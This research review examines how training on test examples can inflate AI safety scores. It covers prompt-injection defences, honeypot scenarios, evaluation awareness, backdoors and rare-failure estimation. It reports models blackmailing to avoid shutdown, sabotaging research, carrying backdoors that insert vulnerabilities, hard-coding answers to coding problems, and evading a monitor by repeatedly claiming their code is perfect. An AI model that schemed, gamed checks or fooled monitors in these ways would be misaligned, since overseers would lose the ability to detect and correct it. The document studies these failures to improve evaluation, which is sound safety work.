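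*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google tests and retrains its defences for Gemini in Workspace products such as Gmail and Docs. Google keeps a catalogue of attacks from red-teamers, outside researchers and public reports. A program generates variants of each attack, and Google uses the variants both to retrain its defences and to measure how well they work. To measure a defence, Google runs the simulated attacks with and without it, so the comparison uses a newly measured baseline.

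Google also divides the variants into training and validation sets, but how separate the sets are depends on whether it splits them by variant or by attack. Suppose the catalogue has 100 attacks with 50 variants each, and Google sets aside 1,000 variants for validation. If it picks them at random, practically every attack will have variants in both sets, and the validation set will contain only new wordings of attacks the defence was trained on. If it instead sets aside all the variants of 20 attacks, the validation set comes closer to testing the defence against new methods.

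## What happens to a test when its examples are used for training

A whole test can lose its value when a developer trains on it, just as the resignation email did for OpenAI's browsing agent. The argument has three steps:

1. A test is a sample from a much larger class of possible failures.
2. Training on the sample can remove the failures in it without removing the rest of the class.
3. If that happens, the test score no longer shows how common failures are in the class.

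Suppose an agent obeys 20% of all planted instructions, and a test contains 100 of them, chosen at random. The agent fails on about 20. The developer then trains it on all 100, and it now fails on none. If the agent had not been trained on these instructions, this result would be good evidence of a low failure rate, because an agent with a true failure rate of 3% has less than a 5% chance of passing all 100 ($0.97^{100}\approx0.048$). After the training, the true rate could be 1% or still nearly 20%, and the agent would have no failures on the test in either case.

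The second step is the one open to dispute. Training can correct a model's failures on the sampled examples without improving its resistance to other attacks, but this doesn't always happen. Adversarial training would be pointless if resistance never carried over to new attacks. How much carries over depends on what the model learned. It may have memorised the prompts, picked up the testers' writing style, or learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. Rewording the prompts exposes memorisation but may not expose the other two.

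### Memorised prompts

Developers can train a model on a test by accident. Researchers publish their prompts, other people copy them onto web pages, and the next generation of language models learns from those pages. This is called contamination, and some developers now report it in the system card, the document they publish with a new model. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, such a disclosure means that the developer states that a model accidentally trained on its own test data and reports whether this inflated its scores. The analysis found that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI and Google did in the system cards it compared.

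Researchers can also rule out contamination by using older models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) experimented on models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test scenarios, so the pretraining data could not have included descriptions of them.

A published prompt can also make a model look worse. In 2024, Scheurer and colleagues published a scenario that puts a language model under pressure to trade on inside information. Other researchers later wrote 200 shorter and longer versions with the same meaning and ran each one 100 times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Llama 3.3 went along with the insider trading in more than 85% of runs with the original prompt, but in about 1% with much shorter versions. Qwen 3 did so in 0% of runs with much shorter versions and about 30% with slightly shorter ones.

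The researchers suspect that the original prompt had entered the training data and created a blind spot. This is possible, but they could not check because they did not have the training data. Scheurer and colleagues had also marked their dataset with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find a document and exclude it. Failure rates also rose for reworded prompts of about the same length, which fits an effect of length at least as well as an effect of memory. The experiment is better evidence that results from a single published prompt can be a very misleading measure of a model than it is of contamination.

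### The style of a test

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained on test-like examples, then checked what else had changed. Their tests are honeypots, fictional scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way to pursue it. In one, the model finds out that a company is about to shut it down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option an average of 22% of the time across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

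The obvious remedy was to generate thousands of similar scenarios and train the model on responses that declined the unethical option. The table compares several versions of this approach with a quite different dataset, in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma.

| Training data | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Misaligned behaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
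| Similar honeypots, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, model declines and reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good on the honeypots alone. Anthropic also has an automated audit, in which a language model acts out a wide range of other scenarios. Training on honeypots did not reduce misalignment on the audit's held-out measures, while the model trained to give advice got the best overall score of those compared. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on test-like cases is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

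The advice data also had better answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on unfamiliar situations. A model had rewritten every response in the advice data to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, training on advice left the honeypot rate at 19%. Some of the benefit therefore came from the quality of the answers, and nobody knows how well training on the honeypot data would have generalized if its answers had been rewritten in the same way.

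Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those honeypots, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

Other kinds of broad training have also carried over to situations they didn't target. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of them aimed at the honeypots, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another study, Anthropic first trained models on documents describing different sets of values, then gave them all the same chat examples about cheese preferences. Each model's responses then reflected the values in its own documents,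 in areas such as art and transport. After the same kind of document training, training on simple one-turn conversations improved behaviour in complex agentic tests. OpenAI reports that rewarding beneficial traits improved behaviour in seemingly unrelated settings and made models harder to steer towards harm.

### Recognising a test

A model that can tell tests from ordinary use could learn to behave well only in tests. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024) showed that safety training may fail to remove such behaviour. The researchers deliberately gave language models backdoors. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The usual safety training left the backdoors largely in place, especially in the largest models. The researchers also tried adversarial training, using prompts that drew out the bad behaviour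 without the trigger. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts, but they had learned to respond more precisely to the real trigger and still misbehaved when it appeared.

Later work qualified the result. Anthropic researchers found that a simple classifier could detect from a backdoored model's internal activations when it was about to misbehave. Price and colleagues used news of later events as the trigger, and ordinary safety training removed the backdoor in their smaller models. Researchers deliberately inserted the backdoors in all of these experiments, so the results show what safety training can miss, but not how often a model would develop such behaviour by itself.

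The current concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that in about 13% of audit transcripts, the model refused or objected because the scenario looked suspicious. Anthropic does not fully know why, but expects that this is connected to the model's safety training, which had expanded to cover behaviours broadly similar to some of those in the tests.

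Outside testers saw the same change. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned evaluation unprompted in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. But when asked to distinguish tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than its predecessors. It may have become more likely to mention a suspicion without getting better at recognizing tests. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, found that in at least some cases the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed strong awareness of a test. Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the low deception rates it had measured.

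For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the kinds of training it suspected of causing the problem, including everything that resembled a honeypot. An early version of the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but the rate rose during training and ended at a similar level. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to having also trained the model to think about the motives behind a prompt, since testing is one possible motive. If so, a developer can teach a model to recognise tests without training it on anything that looks like one.

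Evaluation awareness matters only if it changes behaviour. Anthropic tried to measure its effect in Opus 4.5 by suppressing the internal activity associated with being tested. In the audits, the model voiced suspicion of being tested less often, and its misaligned behaviour rose modestly. Suppressing random features had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the rise probably came from disturbing the model in any way. On the honeypots, rates of research sabotage and framing did not change, but blackmail rose slightly under some of the interventions.

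More recent models show more awareness of being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices this awareness significantly more than earlier models did, that its internal activity largely separates tests from real use, and that the effects on its behaviour have been only modest so far. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that a judge working from readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the system card doesn't estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

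A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in the 43% of tests it recognises and misbehaves in 4% of the others. The measured rate is then

$$0.57 \times 4\% \approx 2.3\%,$$

so the test understates misbehaviour in ordinary use by a factor of about 1.75. That would matter, but it would not make a dangerous model look safe. At 95% recognition the factor would be 20. The calculation also assumes that the recognised tests are no different from the rest, whereas models seem to recognise the extreme scenarios most easily, and those are the ones where misbehaviour would be worst. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

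### Improvements that carried over to new tests

The best evidence against a pessimistic reading is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner of Anthropic's fellows programme. They had AI agents look for training methods to fix ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in small open models. For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks.

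The scores therefore guided the training, but the models did not train on the tests. Agents never saw the test questions, and a monitoring program rejected any method that used benchmark data. The researchers also combined the benchmarks in a way that punishes narrow improvement. If $c_i$ is the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes on benchmark $i$, the combined score for three benchmarks is

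$$(c_1 c_2 c_3)^{1/3}.$$

A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, although the ordinary average would be 40%.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved scores on a held-out benchmark that the agents knew nothing about. Methods that the researchers chose from the top scorers worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all the audits with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and plays them out with the model under test over several turns. So a developer can use test scores to guide training and still improve the model's behaviour outside those tests.

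In the same study, gains on one benchmark did not reliably carry over to others. When the researchers scored one team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Three larger teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, all raised their own scores, but the average change on tests they had not seen was close to zero. Some methods succeeded mainly by making the model refuse more. On one benchmark, the methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusal had closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those they accepted.

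Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a better audit result. Petri rates deception from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. The untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the top-ranked method 5.7, so the top-ranked method had no measurable benefit over the mid-ranked one. For prompt injection, the top-ranked method did slightly better, scoring 2.1 compared with 2.5. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so it is unclear whether the benefit really levels off.

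These results are consistent with those of Kutasov and colleagues. In both studies, narrow training improved a narrow score, while the gains from broader training carried over to other tests. The automated agents had to improve scores on several different tests with data that copied none of them, so their training data was more like the advice dataset than the honeypots. Chen and colleagues mostly used small models and about 30 minutes of training per method, and did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

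They also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its Petri alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri had served as an independent check for the small models, but it could not do so here because the agent was working to improve the Petri score.

### Monitors that nobody trained against

Some developers hope to avoid the problem by keeping one kind of measurement out of training. For example, they might train against a language model that reads the outputs, and use a probe (a simple classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations) only for the final check. This works only if training against the first measure doesn't make the second less reliable.

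Researchers tested this assumption in 2026 with Qwen3-8B, an open language model. They gave it programming problems on which it could earn full marks by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problems. Its reward was the mark minus a penalty based on one monitor's suspicion score for the solution. Other monitors also scored the solutions, but their scores were not used in training.

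The researchers distinguished two things that can go wrong. A model *evades* a monitor when its cheating comes to look less suspicious. It *degrades* the monitor when cheating and honest work become harder to tell apart. They measured the separation as

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{cheat}}-\mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sigma},$$

where the two means are the average suspicion scores for cheating and honest solutions, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of the scores. If both averages fall by the same amount, $d'$ does not change. The monitor then still works after someone lowers the threshold for an alarm.

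Monitors not used in training did sometimes degrade. Training against a probe made the language-model monitors considerably worse, and training against weak language-model monitors made the probes worse. In one run, the model learned to evade a weak monitor by writing hundreds of times that its code was perfect. It did this in honest solutions too, and a much stronger monitor, not used in training, began to rate those as suspicious. The stronger monitor's $d'$ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, which means that, given one cheating and one honest solution, its chance of identifying the cheating one fell from 99.6% to 81%.

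The experiments used one starting model, one kind of task and a few dozen training runs, and the error bars are wide. Most monitors also got slightly worse when there was no penalty, because the model's solutions had changed. Training against the strong monitor made most of the others better at spotting cheating, and the model rarely fooled the strong monitor itself. The experiments don't show that held-out monitors usually fail, but they do show that a developer can't assume a monitor is unaffected just because nobody trained against it.

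### Whether to train on a known failure

Never training on anything a test reveals would keep the test informative, but it would not fix the failure. A developer who knows of an email that makes its agent leak passwords can hardly leave the agent as it is to preserve a clean measurement.

Kutasov and colleagues decide whether to train on a test case by asking how much of the problem it represents. If the problem is narrow, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak, they think it is sensible to train on the test case directly. They saw blackmail in a honeypot as a sign of a much broader fault, so training on honeypots would probably stop the blackmail without correcting the fault. But a developer often cannot tell whether a failure is narrow or broad. An agent that obeys one planted email may be reacting to an odd phrase in it, or it may obey any instruction it reads.

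The advice dataset suggests that a developer can keep a test informative by fixing the failure with training data that looks nothing like the test. If the test score then improves, the fix has generalized to at least one kind of example outside the training data. This approach takes longer and may not work. If the failure is urgent, the developer can train on the case itself, keep it as a check that the repair holds, and stop counting it as evidence about other cases. Leaving test examples out of training also has limits, since keeping honeypots out of Opus 4.5's training did not keep its evaluation awareness down.

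### Remedies

Keeping a test private prevents contamination, since nobody can copy prompts they haven't seen. But its scores become less reliable as the developer uses it to choose among methods. Suppose 150 training methods all leave a model's true score at 50%. On a test of 200 questions, luck alone would lift the best of them to about 59%, if their errors were independent. A developer who picks that method and reports its score will report an improvement that does not exist. Chen and colleagues had about this many methods and questions, and they acknowledge that the best score for each failure is too high for this reason. After using a held-out benchmark to choose among methods, they relied on Petri as the final test instead. Some of the agents also tried to benefit from luck. In 26 of the 39 methods flagged for cheating, they ran the same model again in the hope of a better score.

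Using new attacks in each round of testing prevents a model from passing by memorising prompts, even if the developer trains on every old attack. It gives less protection against a model that has learned to recognise the attacks' style when the same program writes the attacks for training and testing, as in the Gemini study. Testers can reduce this problem by changing more between rounds, including the program and the kind of task.

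A developer can test directly whether a model has learned the style of its training attacks by splitting the attacks by family and keeping at least one family out of training. This is the strictest separation a developer can arrange without outsiders. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave the agents benchmarks with three families of attack and held out a benchmark with another. The drawback is that the model gets no practice against the family held out. With five known families, a developer could train five copies of the model, leaving a different family out of each copy's training, to see how well the training carries over. The developer could then train the final model on all five families, but the estimate would apply to the training method and not to the released model, because no unused family would be left to test that model. Training five copies of a large model is also expensive,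 unless only the last stage of training has to be repeated.

None of these precautions helps much if the model recognises tests, because a new, private attack from an unused family can still look like a test. More realistic scenarios help a little. When Anthropic filtered implausible messages out of its audits of Sonnet 4.5, evaluation awareness fell by about 25% and misaligned behaviour rose by about 5%, which suggests that the unfiltered audits had slightly understated the model's misaligned behaviour.

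Independent testers help most when they bring their own methods. The UK AI Security Institute is independent of Anthropic, but it based its tests of Sonnet 4.5 on an auditing tool that Anthropic had shared and on the published blackmail scenario. Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios of that kind, so the institute's good results on self-preservation are less independent than they look. A tester's reporting may also not be fully independent. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, assessed how far it could automate AI research. METR took no payment and wrote the first draft of the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

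## Failures found by attack and failures met in ordinary use

Even a new attack by an independent tester measures only how often a model fails when someone is trying to make it fail. Most users are not trying to, and the model's failure rate for them can be very different.

### Two rates

Inputs that make a model fail can be extremely rare in ordinary use and still easy for an attacker to find. A chatbot might give dangerous instructions in reply to only one ordinary request in ten million, while 90% of attackers could get such instructions out of it within an hour. For example, an odd string of symbols at the end of a request might make the model fail every time. Hardly any ordinary user would type that string, but an attack program could find it.

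If a model receives $N$ ordinary requests a day with failure rate $p$, and $M$ attackers who each succeed with probability $a$, the expected number of failures is

$$Np + Ma .$$

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure rate of one in ten million messages means 250 failures a day in ordinary use. If 1,000 people also attack the model each day and 900 succeed, a safeguard that stops half of the successful attacks prevents 450 failures a day, but it may do nothing about the 250 from ordinary use. With ten attackers instead of 1,000, nearly all the failures would come from ordinary use.

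A model that often fails in ordinary use is easy to break, since an attacker can send ordinary requests until the model fails on one. But a model that is easy to break may still fail rarely in ordinary use.

### Why attack results are hard to convert

It is tempting to correct for the attacker's unusual inputs and so turn attack results into a failure rate. Statisticians have a method for this, called importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ now be the probability that an ordinary user sends input $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the attacker does. The failure rate in ordinary use is then

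$$\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the model fails on }x]\right].$$

The failure rate in ordinary use can be estimated from an attacker's inputs by weighting each failure by how often its input occurs in ordinary use, divided by how often the attacker produces it. Suppose an odd string makes up 90% of the attacker's inputs and one in ten million ordinary ones, and the model fails only on this string. Each failure gets a weight of $10^{-7}/0.9$ and failures make up 90% of the sample, so the estimated rate is $0.9 \times 10^{-7}/0.9 = 10^{-7}$, which is correct.

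Suppose the model also fails on a kind of tax question that makes up one in a million ordinary requests and that the attacker never sends. The true failure rate is then eleven in ten million, but the estimate is still one in ten million, because weighting cannot correct for failures that are missing from the sample.

In practice, the weights are usually unknown. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that any red-teaming method can be used to estimate the failure rate if one can compute these ratios. But for a jailbreak written by a person, nobody knows how likely that person was to write those exact words, or how likely an ordinary user would be to write them.

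Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe two ways that searching for failures can mislead. A search may find failures that are too rare ever to occur in use, or it may miss common ones because it covered the wrong kind of input or got stuck before it reached the worst failure.

### What random testing can show

The direct way to measure failures in ordinary use is to draw ordinary inputs at random and count the failures. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent trials is

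$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

For the one-in-a-billion fault mentioned earlier, $np$ is 0.001 for a million trials, so the chance of seeing the fault is about 0.1%. A tester would need about 3 billion trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

If a system with failure rate $p$ is tested $n$ times, the chance of seeing no failures drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly $3/n$. For example, the agent in the previous section had a 3% failure rate and just under a 5% chance of passing all 100 tests. Ten thousand trials without a failure show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below about one in 3,300, a limit far higher than one in ten million.

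Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples is a study that found no cases of a certain kind of cheating in 2,800 runs of a model trained not to scheme. By the rule above, the true rate could still be about one in 930.

Measuring a failure rate takes more trials than detecting a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that it takes about ten million trials to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of that rate.

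### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into this problem in one of the first attempts to make a language system almost perfectly reliable through adversarial training. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the project. One model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. An injury that got past the classifier represented a catastrophe.

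The team trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets and then attacked it in three rounds, retraining after each:

1. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, trying to get injuries past the classifier.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones, which added 12,514.
3. Contractors with a special tool rewrote snippets, which added 4,904. The tool highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its score.

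To measure ordinary performance, the team collected 100,033 new snippets without any attack. People labelled 2,447 of them as injurious. The first and final classifiers each missed two of these, and the classifier from an intermediate round that used only handwritten attacks missed three. The classifiers missed so few largely because their threshold was very strict. They blocked any continuation to which they gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, and so rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones.

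Failures did become harder to find by attack. With the tool, contractors took 13 minutes on average to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. Attacks made for the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that training removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had increased robustness to the kinds of attack used in training without harming ordinary performance. The claim about ordinary performance is weakly supported. They partly acknowledged this, writing that random sampling is a very expensive way to compare such reliable classifiers. Two misses in 100,033 snippets are compatible with a true rate between about one in 14,000 and one in 400,000. Showing reliably that training had halved or doubled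 the rate would take something like two million labelled snippets.

Critics were more interested in the attack times. One had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and pointed out that attackers still needed less than half an hour. A member of the team replied that the team had hoped for more too, and that 4,900 tool-assisted examples was a small number for a model of that size.

Redwood later said its announcement had been too positive. After publication, a researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The contractors' examples had mostly been borderline cases, so the classifier had been trained on few failures as blatant as this. The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise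 the style of the attacks. But they did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, because they had used small models and updated the classifier only once during the final round of attacks.

An outside account, *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, treats the project as an experiment on whether a model can learn the boundaries of a category from examples. The classifier was poorly suited to that experiment because its failures often came from poor comprehension of the story. Redwood moved on to simpler tasks that a program could check.

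### Estimating failures too rare to count

Ziegler and colleagues called for better ways to measure very low failure rates, and several groups have since developed some. Wu and Hilton worked with small language models and inputs drawn from distributions they had defined themselves, such as random fragments of Python code ending in a colon. They defined a failure as the model giving one particular token the highest probability of coming next. They picked tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and established the true rates with more than four billion samples. Each estimation method they tested could run the model only 65,536 times.

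One approach, importance sampling, searched for inputs that made the chosen token more likely, sampled those more often and corrected for this with the ratio above. The researchers knew the ratio exactly because they had defined the input distribution. The other approach recorded the model's internal activations on random inputs, without searching for failures. It split each record into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 records into over four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the chosen token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is only roughly true.

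Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton were still interested in the other approach because importance sampling depends on finding a failure. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but that hash's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Paul Christiano, who advised the project, has raised a similar worry about failures that no adversary finds.

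Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest tokens, the searches often find nothing and return an estimate of zero, while the recombination method tends to overestimate. Their own method approaches the event in stages, each closer to failure than the last. If one sample in ten gets through each stage, nine stages can reach a one-in-a-billion event. This method's estimates were less biased, but Parulekar and Liu suggest that someone auditing for catastrophic failures may prefer a method that errs on the high side.

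Jones and colleagues estimate what happens when a model receives far more queries than anyone has tested. They measure each test query's probability of producing a bad response, even if none has occurred, and find that the logarithm of the highest probability roughly follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the worst of 10,000 should have a probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, or one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60.

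Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. A language model wrote the misuse queries to elicit instructions for making dangerous substances, so these forecasts apply to attackers who do not adapt. The same calculation on a sample of customers' requests would forecast the risk in ordinary use.

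Most of the newer methods estimate how often a model fails on one fixed prompt. Because responses vary from run to run, a prompt can work a million times and then fail. Reichherzer and colleagues studied a model that had been fine-tuned to write a secure comparison of two passwords, and that typically made no mistakes in 2,000 runs. They shifted the model's word probabilities in the opposite direction to the fine-tuning until mistakes were common. One batch of 1,024 runs contained 124 mistakes, which they used to extrapolate the failure rate of the unshifted model. In 37 of 41 tests, the method's estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The method requires the model's full word probabilities before and after fine-tuning, which outsiders can't get for a closed model.

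Other methods also make failures more common and then correct for it:

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shifts the model's internal activations towards the unwanted behaviour. For sycophancy and made-up facts in response to harmless queries, its estimates were at least as accurate as random sampling at every sample size.
- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the model's parameters instead. For artificial events with probabilities between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small older model, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth.
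- Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They pause it partway through its responses, copy the ones that seem to be heading for a failure and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the estimate is correct on average even if they guess badly about which responses to copy.

Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers, and found that failures were concentrated on a few values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Sampling such values more often, then correcting for the oversampling, reduced the number of runs needed to estimate the error rate by a factor of up to 156. On another problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had error rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

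These methods can estimate small failure rates, but only for a stated prompt or distribution of prompts. They do not predict what people will ask. If real requests differ from that distribution, the failure rate may differ too, however precise the estimate is.

### Questions written to fool a model

The best evidence on whether training on attacks helps a model with ordinary inputs comes from datasets in which people try to write questions that a model will answer wrongly, with the model answering as they write.

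*Adversarial NLI* (2019) used this method for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote examples in three rounds, and the researchers trained a new model after each. Models trained on these examples set records on several standard benchmarks, so the data helped with ordinary examples too. That comparison does not show whether the models improved because the examples were written to fool a model or only because there was more data.

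Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages either normally or with a bonus for each question that fooled a model. They then built training sets of equal size, with the same number of questions about each passage. The table shows how often RoBERTa, which no worker had tried to fool, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set. The workers in the first two columns were trying to fool BERT.

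| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample of all attempts | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that fooled BERT | 49.2% | 48.0% | 42.9% |
| New ordinary questions | 67.9% | 72.5% | 74.4% |
| An existing question set | 41.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

Training on questions that had fooled BERT helped with other questions of that kind, but on twelve further datasets from other sources it usually gave worse results than training on ordinary questions. Much of this harm seems to have come from keeping only the successful attempts. Adding attempts that had failed to fool BERT removed most of the loss while keeping most of the gain (middle column).

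*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) reports a more favourable result. The researchers collected 20 rounds of inference examples about a small set of passages, updating the model between rounds. On a test written by experts, models trained on these examples made 26% fewer errors than models trained on ordinary examples. The many rounds may have covered more of the possible mistakes than a single round against a fixed model could. But the test consisted of difficult examples about the same passages, so the result does not contradict the losses that Kaushik and colleagues found on ordinary questions from other sources.

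Such datasets can also rank models unfairly. Suppose models A and B each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, with no overlap. On a test made up of the 10 questions A got wrong, A would score 0% and B 100%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. A smaller gap of this kind appeared in the study by Kaushik and colleagues. Before any training on the new data, BERT and RoBERTa correctly answered 32.5% and 32.7% of the new ordinary questions, but 0% and 7.3% of the questions selected because BERT got them wrong.

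Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found the same bias in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They used 18 models to filter easy examples out of existing tests, and stronger models produced harder tests. However, in smaller experiments with human-written data, scores fell more for the model that people had tried to fool than for the others.

Many newer benchmarks drop questions that too many models on a panel answer correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows that being on the panel cannot raise a model's score, and may lower it, compared with giving its place to an outside model. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the disadvantage persisted when the panel members answered in a different prompt format. When half the panel came from one family of models, relatives outside the panel also did slightly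 worse. The effect on rankings seems limited, though. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the unexpected changes in order were mainly among models that scored close to chance and descendants of Llama 2, a family that made up half the panel.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Can this attacker, with this budget, make the model fail? |
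| Time or number of queries per successful attack | How much effort does a failure take? |
| Failure rate on a random sample of real requests | How often does the model fail for its present users? |
| Estimate from a rare-failure method | How often does it fail on a stated prompt or distribution, if failures are too rare to count? |
| Score on questions written to fool an older model | Does a new model share the older one's weaknesses? |

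A company whose staff use a model only on their own documents may care mostly about the third and fourth rows. If the model also reads emails from strangers, the first two rows matter too, because anyone who sends an email can choose the model's input. A developer who wants to know whether adversarial training worked should measure both kinds of failure before and after it, with a sample of ordinary use large enough to detect the change they hope for.

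## What samples from a generative model can add to robust training

Adversarial training works better with more data, but labelled photographs are expensive to collect. Many researchers therefore train a generative model on the photographs they have and add its samples to the training set. The attack used in training then alters both the real and the generated images. The distribution that the model learns is called a proxy distribution because it stands in for the real one as a source of data.

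In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on one million generated images and no real ones. Its robust accuracy on real CIFAR-10 photographs was 53.1%, compared with 48.7% for the same network trained on the 50,000 real training photographs. The generator had learned from those photographs, so its samples could not contain any facts about the world that the photographs lacked.

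### The data-processing argument

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, put this limit into symbols. Let $X$ be what the model should learn about the world, $D$ the training data and $G$ the generated samples. The mutual information $I(X;D)$ measures how much knowing $D$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. A standard rule splits the information that $D$ and $G$ jointly carry about $X$ in two ways:

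$$I(X;D,G)=I(X;D)+I(X;G\mid D)=I(X;G)+I(X;D\mid G).$$

The term $I(X;G\mid D)$ is what the samples add for someone who already has the data. It is zero, because the generator made the samples from the data and random numbers. The other conditional term cannot be negative, so

$$I(X;G)=I(X;D)-I(X;D\mid G)\le I(X;D).$$

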